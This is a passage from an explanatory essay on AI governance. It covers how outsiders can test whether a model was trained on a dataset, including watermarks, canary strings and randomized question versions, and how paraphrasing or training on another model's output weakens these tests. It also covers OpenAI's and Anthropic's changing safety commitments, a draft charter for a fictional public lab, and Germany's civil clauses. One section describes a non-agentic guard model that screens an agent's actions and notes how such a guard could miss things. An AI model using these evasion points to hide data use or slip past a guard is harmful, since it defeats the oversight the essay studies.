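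Ostrand can't easily object when companies withhold results, because it withholds some of its own for similar reasons. But the missing publications make its citation counts hard to interpret. If companies cite the detector less often this year, they may have stopped using it, stopped publishing, or changed which work they cite. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite unfunded work less.

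### What the use changed

Even a complete list of users would not answer the board's main question, because a developer can use a method and gain almost nothing from it. Researchers measure the gain by ablation, in which they remove one component from a training method and see how much more computing the model then needs to reach the same performance. If it needs three times as much, the component's compute-equivalent gain is 3.

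In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this approach to investigate an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the components they removed had each improved efficiency less than twofold. The choice between common learning-rate schedules, which set how strongly a model adjusts at each stage of training, made a negligible difference to efficiency. A developer that adopted a new schedule and cited its inventors used their research, but may have gained only steadier training.

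The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9. Similarly, Ostrand's detector might save 5 percent when it is the only filter, but much less for a developer that already selects its data well.

Two changes accounted for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. One was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The other was the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data. At 2023 computing budgets, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the first, a 3.7-fold gain from the second, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they included, which multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to compare gains that multiply, the two changes make up 88 percent of the total.

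The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so it could be well off. The Transformer's measured advantage was a factor of about 8 at an easy level of performance and 29 at a harder one. The small pilots that Ostrand's board asks for could understate a saving in the same way.

The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues can account for. They suggest that the difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small inventions or errors in their own extrapolation. A method that saves 5 percent of the computing raises efficiency by a factor of about 1.05, so about 36 such methods combined could explain the difference. Nobody could tell whether Ostrand's method was one of them.

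It is just as hard to trace a model's gains back to earlier research. The Transformer relies on attention, a technique that lets a network weigh different parts of a text. A mostly academic group with members in Montreal published the technique in 2014 for use in translation. An ablation, which compares versions of a model with and without a component, attributes the whole gain to the switch to Transformers and none to the earlier work on attention. A developer's report on a new model may cite neither the 2014 paper nor the Transformer paper, although the model wouldn't work without their methods.

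Even a complete record of a project can fail to show which published research it used. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project in which an AI agent improved an image classifier by 27 percentage points and logged every change. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from the first change it kept. About a quarter of the rest, or about 5 percent of the total, came from ideas that the agent took from published papers. But the first change was to add a feedforward sublayer, a standard part of every Transformer since 2017. Although the agent had no access to papers at that stage, its language model had almost certainly learned about such layers from its training text. The idea therefore appears in the log as the agent's own, though it probably came from the literature.

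A published method that every developer adopts improves all their models, so it explains little of the difference in performance between two models released in the same month. Papers may therefore matter at the frontier even though *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) found that greater computing power explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance between models there.

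An ablation also doesn't show how soon somebody else would have found the method, so the board still needs the record of rediscoveries that it keeps for withheld results. It can add signs of use to the same record, but it should mark the saving as a guess unless a developer publishes an ablation. Graduates who have joined a frontier developer may well know the answer, but their employment contracts usually forbid them to share it.

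### Testing a model for traces of data

Datasets leave more direct evidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability it assigns to the texts in its training set. Ostrand can therefore check whether a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the text of one of Ostrand's medical questions.

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training set. In a laboratory, researchers can train many comparison models with and without the text. An outsider usually has only one finished model and can only check the probability it assigns to the text, which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls one-round membership inference. That probability may be high only because the text uses stock phrases, even if the model was never trained on it.

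Early tests of whether a language model was trained on particular texts seemed to work, but researchers often compared articles from before the model's training data ended with articles from afterwards. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is misleading. An article about a balloon over North America in 2023 differs in topic and wording from articles written before 2017, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting whether the model was trained on either. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) reports that when researchers drew both groups from the same source, every method they evaluated did no better than guessing.

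*Excess Separability* (2026) describes one such check, in which Duan and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on texts from the Pile and got results barely above chance. They suggested that this was because large models are trained on most texts only about once, and because near-copies of an unseen text may be in the training set anyway. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides a way to measure the effect of mismatched texts. It tests 15 methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, using one collection in which the training and unseen texts match in date, quality and vocabulary, and another in which they don't.

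Zhang and colleagues think better methods won't solve the problem. Before accusing a developer, Ostrand has to know how often its test would flag an innocent one. To find out, it would need versions of the same model trained without its questions, and no outsider can make those.

Dataset inference tests a whole collection, which is statistically much easier than testing a single text. Suppose a membership test flags 5 percent of texts that a model never saw and 10 percent of those it trained on. The result for a single question is nearly worthless. Across Ostrand's 300 questions, the test should flag about 15 if the model never saw them and 30 if it trained on them all. If the errors are independent, a model that never saw them would reach 30 flags less than once in a thousand tests. But if the questions use such standard medical language that the test flags 10 percent of them even when they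 are new to the model, a developer who never used them would also get about 30 flags.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which proposed the method for language models, relies on a comparison set that the owner never published. A trusted arbiter would run the test with access to the model's probabilities. The two sets must be closely alike, and most owners haven't held back part of their work for this purpose. A later version has a language model write the missing comparison texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried this version on collections the size of a benchmark and got the right answer in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 expected from guessing. The test was mostly detecting the difference between real and generated text. That difference nearly vanished in at least one case with a much larger collection, so the method may work better for a newspaper archive than for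 a set of 300 questions.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version of dataset inference that needs only the model's ordinary answers. The method fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the items.

### Marking the data before release

Ostrand can make detection easier by changing its data before publishing them. Some benchmark makers put the same random string of characters in every file, mainly so that careful developers can find the files and leave them out of training. If a model can recite the string, its training data contained the string, but possibly only on a page about the benchmark. A developer can also delete the string and keep the questions.

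Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing the string at random from a known set and hiding it in the page's code, where human readers won't notice and copy it. The tester then ranks every string in the set by the probability the model assigns it. If the set has 1,000 strings and the published one ranks in the top ten, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 percent.

A filter can easily spot a random string. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, instead insert plausible passages about an invented thing and its properties. They designed the method for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Ostrand could invent a clinic, but it should not invent a drug, because someone might believe the drug is real.

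A watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording. At each step, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the program writing the text slightly favours green tokens (words or parts of words). In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage that should contain about nine green tokens by chance contains 28. The probability of this happening without a watermark is 7 × 10^−14. A model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the same preference, an effect that *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls radioactivity.

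The evidence for this effect comes from fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller set of examples. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a test could detect watermarked text that made up 5 percent of the fine-tuning set, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that the result was chance. If Ostrand's 300 questions contain 60,000 tokens, they would make up at least 5 percent of a fine-tuning set only if the set had 1.2 million tokens or fewer.

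The method in *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) can detect a collection that makes up a much smaller share of a model's training text, less than 0.001 percent. It involves generating several paraphrases of each text and publishing one that a separate scoring model rates about as likely as the original. But 0.001 percent of 10 trillion tokens is still 100 million tokens, about 1,700 times as much text as Ostrand has.

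| Test | What Ostrand must have kept | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Texts of the same kind and date that the model certainly never saw | Probabilities for the text |
| Dataset inference | An unpublished sample from the same source | Usually probabilities; one version needs only answers |
| Random marker string | The set of possible strings and proof of the draw | Probabilities for every string |
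| Invented facts | A list of the facts | Ordinary questions and answers |
| Green-list watermark | The secret key | A large amount of the model's output, or its probabilities |
| Chosen paraphrases | The published version and the scoring model | Probabilities |

Many companies don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to text that a customer supplies. An institute that shares data under a signed agreement should ask for access to these probabilities in advance, because a developer under suspicion is unlikely to grant it.

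### Fifty questions in ten versions

Ostrand can also apply the random draw to the questions. Before it publishes 50 of them, it writes ten versions of each that differ only in a medically unimportant detail, such as the patient's surname. It picks one version of each at random, publishes it and keeps the other nine secret. It also deposits all 500 versions and the results of the draw with an outside body, so that nobody can accuse it of making the selection afterwards.

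When a new model comes out, Ostrand measures the probability the model assigns to each of the ten versions of every question, then counts how often the published version is the most probable. If the model was not trained on the published versions, they should be the most probable for about 5 of the 50 questions. The chance of this happening for exactly k questions is C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k), where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 50. Ten or more would occur by chance in about 2.5 percent of tests, and fifteen or more in about one test in 13,500.

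Date and style can't distort this result, because all ten versions share them. The versions don't have to be equally natural either. A model may always rate a patient called Smith as more likely than one called Quist, but a random draw picks the version it rates most likely only one time in ten.

A count of 15 or more is therefore very strong evidence that the published versions influenced the model. It doesn't prove that the developer took them from Ostrand. A student may have copied the questions to a forum, which the developer then collected along with the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point with Harry Potter. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the hero's name than to an invented one, because so many other pages mention him. The count also doesn't show whether the questions made the model better at medicine.

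A count below 15 proves much less. Suppose training on the questions makes the published version the favourite 40 percent of the time. The expected count is then 20, and the actual count reaches 15 in about 95 percent of cases. If training raises the share only to 20 percent, the expected count is 10, and the actual count reaches 15 in only 6 percent of cases. With 500 questions, the test would detect even this weaker preference almost every time, but Ostrand would have to write 5,000 versions.

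Paraphrasing is the simplest way to weaken the preference. If a developer has a model reword every question before training, the rewording may drop the surnames, and the count then returns to about 5 even though the developer's own model has learned the medicine. If the rewording keeps the surnames, some of the preference probably survives. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much paraphrasing weakens this test. Ostrand can make the detail harder to drop by varying something the answer depends on, such as the patient's weight in a question about a dose, because a paraphrase that changes the weight makes the answer wrong.

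Training on another model's output makes both results harder to interpret. Suppose one developer trains on Ostrand's questions, and a second trains on text that the first one's model wrote. If that text repeats the published weights and surnames, the second model may score 15 or more although its developer never used the dataset. If the text contains only the medical lessons, the second developer benefits without leaving a sign. Watermarks can have the same problem. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that one model can learn another's watermark from its output, and that the learned watermark disappears after fine-tuning on ordinary text. After a high count, Ostrand should first ask the developer where its data came from, because an innocent company may be able to show that it bought the data.

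Running the test also shows the developer the nine secret versions, so Ostrand should save some questions for later models. If the company offers only ordinary answers, Ostrand can leave the detail blank, list the ten possibilities in random order and ask the model to choose. The same calculation applies, and the developer can still see the secret versions.

If a developer uses the questions only to compare training methods, these tests cannot detect that use because the developer's models contain no trace of the questions. Only the developer's records could reveal it.

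## Writing a charter that keeps a public laboratory out of the race

Ostrand has 256 processors, so the worst it can do is help a frontier developer, but a public laboratory (a research body that one or more states fund and govern) could become a frontier developer itself. Several European politicians and researchers want their governments to found such a laboratory for AI. They usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together.

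Suppose seven governments agree to found the fictional Skerry Laboratory, with a budget of 1 billion euros a year. They want it to work out how people can control advanced AI, and none of them wants it to join the race. They ask Ostrand's director for a charter that will still keep it out of the race in ten years, when other ministers and researchers are in charge.

### How a laboratory drifts into the race

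Skerry can enter the race without anyone there deciding to, because its researchers will want powerful models for honest reasons. OpenAI reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If Skerry can study only weak systems, developers may ignore its results and its best people may leave. So it trains a larger model to stay relevant, and a year later it needs an even larger one because the companies have built more capable models.

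Funders also push a public laboratory toward the race. Stefania Bonaldi, who is responsible for innovation policy in Italy's Democratic Party, argues in Il Riformista's *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi* for a public European centre with safety and ethics at its core. She also presents it as a "third way" without which Europe risks being crushed between American and Chinese companies, and mentions estimates of 700 million to 1 billion euros a year. A minister who defends that budget on those grounds will eventually ask whether Europe has a model as good as the American ones, and won't be satisfied with a paper on interpretability.

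Staff and suppliers could also push Skerry toward the race. Few people outside the AI companies have trained a very large model, so Skerry will hire people who spent years raising benchmark scores. Its chip supplier will want a large training run that it can advertise.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

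Few companies have promised anything so drastic, but the clause left OpenAI alone to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was, and to settle the details case by case. The clause didn't cover reckless rivals, although racing them is more dangerous than racing careful ones. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy by itself would not be enough. As long as OpenAI succeeded, no rival would get ahead and the promise to stop would never take effect.

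In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to give itself the right incentives. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from the statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the yearly versions and finds that the 2024 one had shrunk from several sentences to a single one about benefiting all of humanity. An employee who thinks the company has strayed from its purpose now has very little text to cite, although dropping a word doesn't make a company careless.

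*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five new principles for OpenAI but omits the old charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But OpenAI left the old charter on its website, so it isn't clear whether the promise still holds.

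Altman justifies the new direction by arguing that general AI should be in as many hands as possible, because otherwise a few companies could hold all the power. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, he compares artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" that nobody should have. Someone worried about such concentrated power has a decent reason to reject the 2018 clause, which would have put OpenAI's staff and computers behind a single project, though Altman doesn't make that argument in the principles. He also says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power because universal prosperity requires cheap AI for everyone, but a company that only wanted to win the race would have reason to make the same purchases.

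### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more precise commitment in 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that matched levels of capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who developed the idea with METR, says one original goal was to force companies to work on safeguards urgently.

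That part seems to have worked. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making it build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. Even so, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional pause. It gives three reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.
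- **Governments were slow.** Anthropic had hoped that its findings would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the political mood shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to comply.** The strictest level of protection against theft by hostile states is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

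Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains conditional promises to delay its most capable models. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. If all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

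This argument has some merit. GovAI thinks the new policy brings real gains in transparency, but also sees a risk that other companies will weaken theirs. However, almost any frontier laboratory can make the same argument if its leaders believe they are more careful than their competitors, as Skerry's surely would. A charter that lets Skerry build a frontier model and then relies on it to pause is therefore weak, and it would be easier for Skerry never to build the model than to pause afterward.

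### What the proposed laboratories would build and share

CERN's 1953 convention is an imperfect precedent for Skerry. It excludes work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. In physics these two conditions support each other, because a published result can't be one country's secret. In AI, open publication would keep any one government from monopolising Skerry's methods, but it would also give those methods to every frontier developer.

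The convention also doesn't prevent CERN from helping an AI company. In October 2026 CERN announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the agreement gives Mistral, which is trying to compete in frontier science, access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. The two plan to build a model called Flare, which will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions and replace some of the specialised programs that identify particles. CERN wants to share the results with all physicists. Flare may not help Mistral build better chatbots, but under Ostrand's rule a board would have asked what Mistral's engineers will learn from building it.

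The most detailed plan for an AI laboratory is *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The laboratory would have four programmes: basic research on understanding and reliability, large models, applications, and hardware. Basic research would get at least 25 percent of computing and staff spending, so that work with quicker results doesn't crowd it out, but that minimum is only an equal share. Small firms would build products on the laboratory's openly released models, which the plan counts as a success.

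This laboratory would join the race, and its designers don't claim otherwise. They want it to strengthen Europe's economy from the first day and "one day" to push forward the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. They ask for 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, about 25 billion of it for data centres. They estimate that 400 million euros would buy and connect about 5,000 advanced processors, so 25 billion would pay for about 312,000. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than ten days.

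Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026. A consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Companies have committed 800 million euros' worth of money, computing time and engineering help over five years, and the chip maker AMD is one of the founding partners. The states are considering a further 100 million processor-hours a year, as much as 11,400 processors can supply running continuously.

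Reports differ on the laboratory's purpose. Libnanews emphasises models of the physical world, simulation and tools for scientists. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models, starting in the second quarter of 2027, that should make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese providers. The management will choose the first programmes, and the founders haven't specified the licences for models and results. The decisions that matter most for a non-contribution rule are therefore still open, and the companies funding the laboratory will be present when they are made.

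The United States has a much larger state programme that is openly competitive. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the Genesis Mission. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data to train scientific models and AI agents that can automate research. In the order, Trump described a race for global technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. Within a month the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia.

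LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, tries to avoid the race by building a different kind of system. Its "Scientist AI" would be non-agentic, meaning it would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. A company could use it to screen an AI agent's actions. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the chance was too high.

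This is the closest of the five to what Skerry's founders want, but it has two problems. A guard less capable than the agent it checks will miss things, so LawZero may need a model near the frontier after all. And anyone who obtains a very good predictor can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the action that would best achieve some goal, then carry out that action.

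| Laboratory | Would build | Would share | What keeps it out of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Physics experiments, now also a physics model | All results | Its subject; the convention excludes only military work |
| "CERN for AI" blueprint | Large general models and applications | Open models at first, licences and services later | Nothing; a quarter of resources goes to basic research |
| European Future AI Initiative | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing announced |
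| Genesis Mission | Scientific models and research agents | Data and computing with selected partners | Nothing |
| LawZero | A predictor without goals | Methods and a guard for other systems | Its choice of system |

### A charter in nine clauses

Skerry needs more than a good research topic, because a later director can change the topic. The draft from Ostrand's director reads:

1. Skerry develops and tests methods for controlling advanced AI systems. It does not build systems to match those of any company or country.
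2. Skerry trains no model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none more capable than the best model that anyone could freely download a year earlier.
3. Every training run above 10^23 FLOP needs separate approval from the safety council.
4. Nobody receives exclusive rights or early access to results. Skerry earns no more than 5 percent of its budget from licences and services.
5. The member states commit their contributions for seven years, in money. None pays more than a quarter.
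6. The safety council has seven members, chosen by scientific academies in countries that don't fund Skerry. It can veto any large run, release or partnership.
7. Outside auditors report every year on all large runs, partners and recipients, and publish the report without the management's consent.
8. Changing clauses 1 to 9 needs the votes of six of the seven states and five council members, twice, a year apart.
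9. Skerry closes after ten years unless an independent panel finds that developers or regulators are using its methods.

### Purpose and size

The limited purpose in clause 1 protects Skerry from ministers who want to redirect it. A positive aim alone leaves too much room for interpretation. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a laboratory that would pioneer "trustworthy general-purpose AI", and a frontier model fits that description if its makers call it trustworthy. The second sentence of clause 1 closes this gap, but only a ceiling stops a director from getting around that sentence by arguing that Skerry needs a frontier model to test its control methods on.

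The blueprint also tells its laboratory to choose problems that nobody else is likely to tackle. This is normally sensible for a public body because it avoids paying twice for the same result, but it can backfire for a laboratory that wants to stay out of the race. One of the blueprint's examples of basic research is a new kind of model that reasons more reliably. If nobody else would have found it, the entire resulting gain in capabilities is due to the laboratory.

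The ceiling in clause 2 counters the pressure to train a larger model every year. Staff can calculate a run's FLOP before it begins, whereas Anthropic's experience shows how long people can argue about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. But the limit becomes looser as training methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over eleven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. After five years at that rate, 10^24 FLOP would train a model that needed 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

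That is why clause 2 also compares Skerry's models with older ones that anyone can download. Skerry then adds little that the world doesn't already have. But this limit rises as freely available models improve, and if they catch up with the frontier, Skerry may reach it too. A director could also download someone else's large model and use the whole 10^24 FLOP to improve it, so the ceiling should include the computing that went into the starting model.

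Clause 3 requires separate approval for large training runs, which helps the laboratory resist pressure to keep expensive machines busy. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of AI chips at four years. If a 25-billion-euro data centre loses its value evenly over that time, it loses about 17 million euros a day. If the machines sat idle while a council spent two months reviewing a training run, the finance director could put the cost at a billion euros. Skerry can weaken this argument by renting processors, or by queuing enough small experiments to keep its machines in use. Researchers could avoid review by splitting a run, as Ostrand's borrowers could, so the threshold has to apply to all the training that goes into one model.

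### Customers and funders

Commercial income gives a laboratory a reason to build what customers want. Under the blueprint, this incentive could grow gradually, because more dangerous models could bring in more money. The laboratory would release its early models openly, then sell licences to selected firms once a model was too risky for open release. It would run models with extreme security risks as a service itself, and the income from that service might exceed what its programmes need.

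Clause 4 caps such income and bans exclusive deals. A company could still gain an advantage by sending engineers to work at Skerry for a year, since they would take home what they learned. Frontier developers could also use Skerry's open results, so Skerry needs the same power to delay publication that Ostrand's board has.

Long-term funding means Skerry doesn't have to impress a finance ministry every autumn. The Centre for Future Generations notes that CERN's members commit for at least seven years, and recommends a similar commitment. Clause 5 requires contributions in money because a state that contributes computing time can withhold it when it dislikes a decision. Inflation can slowly undermine the clause. At 3 percent a year, a fixed contribution of one billion will buy after seven years what 813 million bought at the start, and a company may offer to make up the difference. The charter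 should index contributions to inflation and treat top-ups from listed developers as a breach.

However, a laboratory with seven years of guaranteed funding can start racing without fear of losing that money. The member states could address this by paying into an account that the safety council can freeze, but the council's independence would then matter even more.

### Vetoes and audits

The "CERN for AI" blueprint (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a board of politicians representing their countries and two boards of independent experts. The experts would advise on which models to scale up or release, and the politicians would decide, "without formal external oversight". The blueprint argues that AI is political anyway, and that pretending to be neutral would only invite covert influence. That is a fair point, but the politicians are also responsible for their countries'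 competitiveness, so they would face the same pressure that a veto has to resist.

Anthropic's arrangement has a similar limit. Its board approves changes to the scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, but the policy doesn't give the trust a veto.

A veto can fail even if it is legally sound. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Although the dispute wasn't openly about racing, it shows that a board can't easily overrule a director if the staff can quickly move to a competitor.

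Governments would more likely capture Skerry's council through appointments. If one of the seven members leaves each year and the states can reject candidates until they get a friendly one, they will control a majority after four years. The blueprint has this weakness because members of its Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, but the national representatives would have to approve them. To avoid this, Clause 6 has foreign academies choose the council's members. The council also needs a few of its own engineers, or it will know only what Skerry's management tells it.

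Publishing audits discourages a laboratory from describing a capability project as a safety project. Petropoulos and colleagues would publish parts of their Mission Alignment Board's audits and protect those parts from management's influence, but someone would still have to decide which parts to publish. Anthropic's policy handles this better by requiring outside experts who review one of the company's risk reports to state publicly whether they agree with its reasons for redacting passages. Skerry could copy this requirement and the policy's ban on reviewers with a financial interest in the company.

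Even good audit rules can weaken without anyone intending harm. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of the information. But three months earlier it had strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the trust demand external reviews. Skerry's auditors should report each such change, because each is easy to miss on its own.

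### Changing the charter and closing the laboratory

Anthropic revised its policy four times in the four and a half months after the February rewrite. That may be reasonable for a policy about fast-changing technology, but a founding promise needs to be harder to change. The amendment threshold in clause 8 makes it hard to change the charter in a sudden panic, such as after another country announces a better model, and the year between the two votes is as important for this as the required majority.

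Votes on changing the charter should take into account the number of states in favor as well as how much they invest. Petropoulos and colleagues propose partly weighting votes by each country's investment. If three of Skerry's members paid 25 percent each and a fourth paid 10, those four would have 85 percent of a purely weighted vote and could outvote the other three under a four-fifths threshold. Clause 8 requires six states to agree, so any two can block a change. CERN is stricter and requires every member state to accept an amendment to its convention.

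A very high threshold for amending the charter encourages people to go around it. OpenAI didn't need to amend its promise to publish principles that leave it out. Skerry's member states could likewise found a second laboratory next door, without a charter, and move the staff and processors there. The draft should therefore bind any organisation to which Skerry transfers people, models or machines. A court may not be able to enforce such a clause against states, and the penalties for a breach need separate rules.

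A laboratory's own staff will resist the closure clause more than any other. By the tenth year Skerry will have several hundred employees, a building and a town that depends on it. If its purpose has failed, people will always be able to find a new one, and someone will probably suggest "keeping Europe at the frontier". A fixed end date makes closure the default, so supporters have to win a vote to keep the laboratory open. Setting that date just before the second set of processors wears out also helps, because continuing would be expensive then anyway.

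The member states can undo clause 9 by appointing a generous panel, or by extending the deadline one year at a time. Closing badly could also do harm. If Skerry's researchers all join frontier developers in the same month when it closes, and take unpublished methods with them, that will be the laboratory's largest indirect contribution to unsafe AI development. The charter should give Skerry two years to wind down, pass useful safety work to universities and testing bodies, and delete any models it has decided not to release.

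### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Critics of a "CERN for AI" can accept all nine clauses and still think the money would be better spent elsewhere. Officials in Washington or Beijing who hear of a new European AI laboratory may assume it is a competitor, whatever its charter promises, and use it to justify their own programmes. Skerry would also hire safety researchers, who are already scarce. These critics think governments need an inspection body that can enter data centres, read developers' training records and test models before release. It could check things Ostrand can't, such as whether a developer used a dataset to compare training methods.

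Inspection is also cheap by comparison. If 500 inspectors each cost 200,000 euros a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be 100 million euros a year. The 30 billion euros that the Centre for Future Generations wants for three years would fund these inspectors for 300 years.

Supporters of a public laboratory can reply that inspectors need methods that nobody has yet. Anthropic knew its own models better than any inspector could, but its tests still couldn't settle whether those models had crossed a threshold for biological risk. Five hundred inspectors with the same tests would face the same ambiguity. Someone has to develop better tests, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for research that might show it should stop. Inspectors also need legal powers. The Centre for Future Generations points out how hard it is for Europe to oversee an industry based mostly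 elsewhere, whereas seven European governments can build a laboratory without the cooperation of foreign companies.

This is a good argument for public research capacity but a poor one for a frontier laboratory. Much of the work on tests and control methods fits under Skerry's ceiling. For the rest, Skerry's researchers need access to developers' systems, and developers are far more likely to grant that access to a body that isn't building a rival. Skerry still won't be able to run some experiments itself, especially those that change how a frontier model is trained from the start, and would have to persuade a developer to run them.

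Governments that can already compel frontier developers to open their records should probably pay for inspectors first and give them a modest laboratory. Skerry's seven founders can't compel anyone in California, so they would do better to start with a laboratory with a low ceiling. They should keep any later inspection body separate from it, so that inspectors never have to judge a model their colleagues built.

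## Enforcing the rule

Skerry's safety council and Ostrand's board can both stop a project that breaks the rules, but only if somebody tells them about it. No institution has had a non-contribution rule for AI long enough to show how often people report such projects. The longest comparable record concerns military research, which scientists in Japan and universities in Germany have promised to avoid since the years after the Second World War.

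### The civil clauses

The Science Council of Japan, the country's official body of scientists, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war. It repeated the promise in 1967, after scientists learned that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. In 2017, two years after the defence ministry began offering grants to universities, the council reaffirmed both declarations. It has no power over a university that takes the money, so it could only ask universities to review such projects themselves.

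The idea of the civil clause spread from Japan, according to Klaus Boehnke, a social scientist and self-described pacifist quoted in Times Higher Education's *Cyber agency puts German universities' pacifism dilemma in focus* (2018). A student union's guide, AStA Uni Paderborn's *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)*, traces the first German clause to an order the Allies gave a Berlin university after 1945. The University of Bremen adopted its clause in 1986. *Introducing civil clauses against expanding military research at German Universities* (Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl, 2018) reports that the university reaffirmed its clause in 1991 and 2012, and that Bremen's higher education act has included a civil clause since 2015.

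Most of the clauses are much more recent. By the student union's count, there were 12 in 2009. Boehnke found that close to 50 were adopted between 2011 and 2015, and according to Science|Business, a campaign group listed 74 institutions with clauses in 2022. Students pushed most of the clauses through, partly because the German army had begun to serve abroad and partly because journalists had found American military funding in German laboratories.

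### Breaches and excuses

In 2013 the press revealed that German universities had taken more than $10 million from the US Defense Department since 2010. One project studied desert locusts with the eventual aim of improving drones. Der Spiegel later put the department's payments since 2008 at $21.7 million. *Germany* (Gomez and Frisch, 2019), an article on the openly partisan World Socialist Web Site, reports that total second-hand. The total covers German universities in general, many of which had no clause to break.

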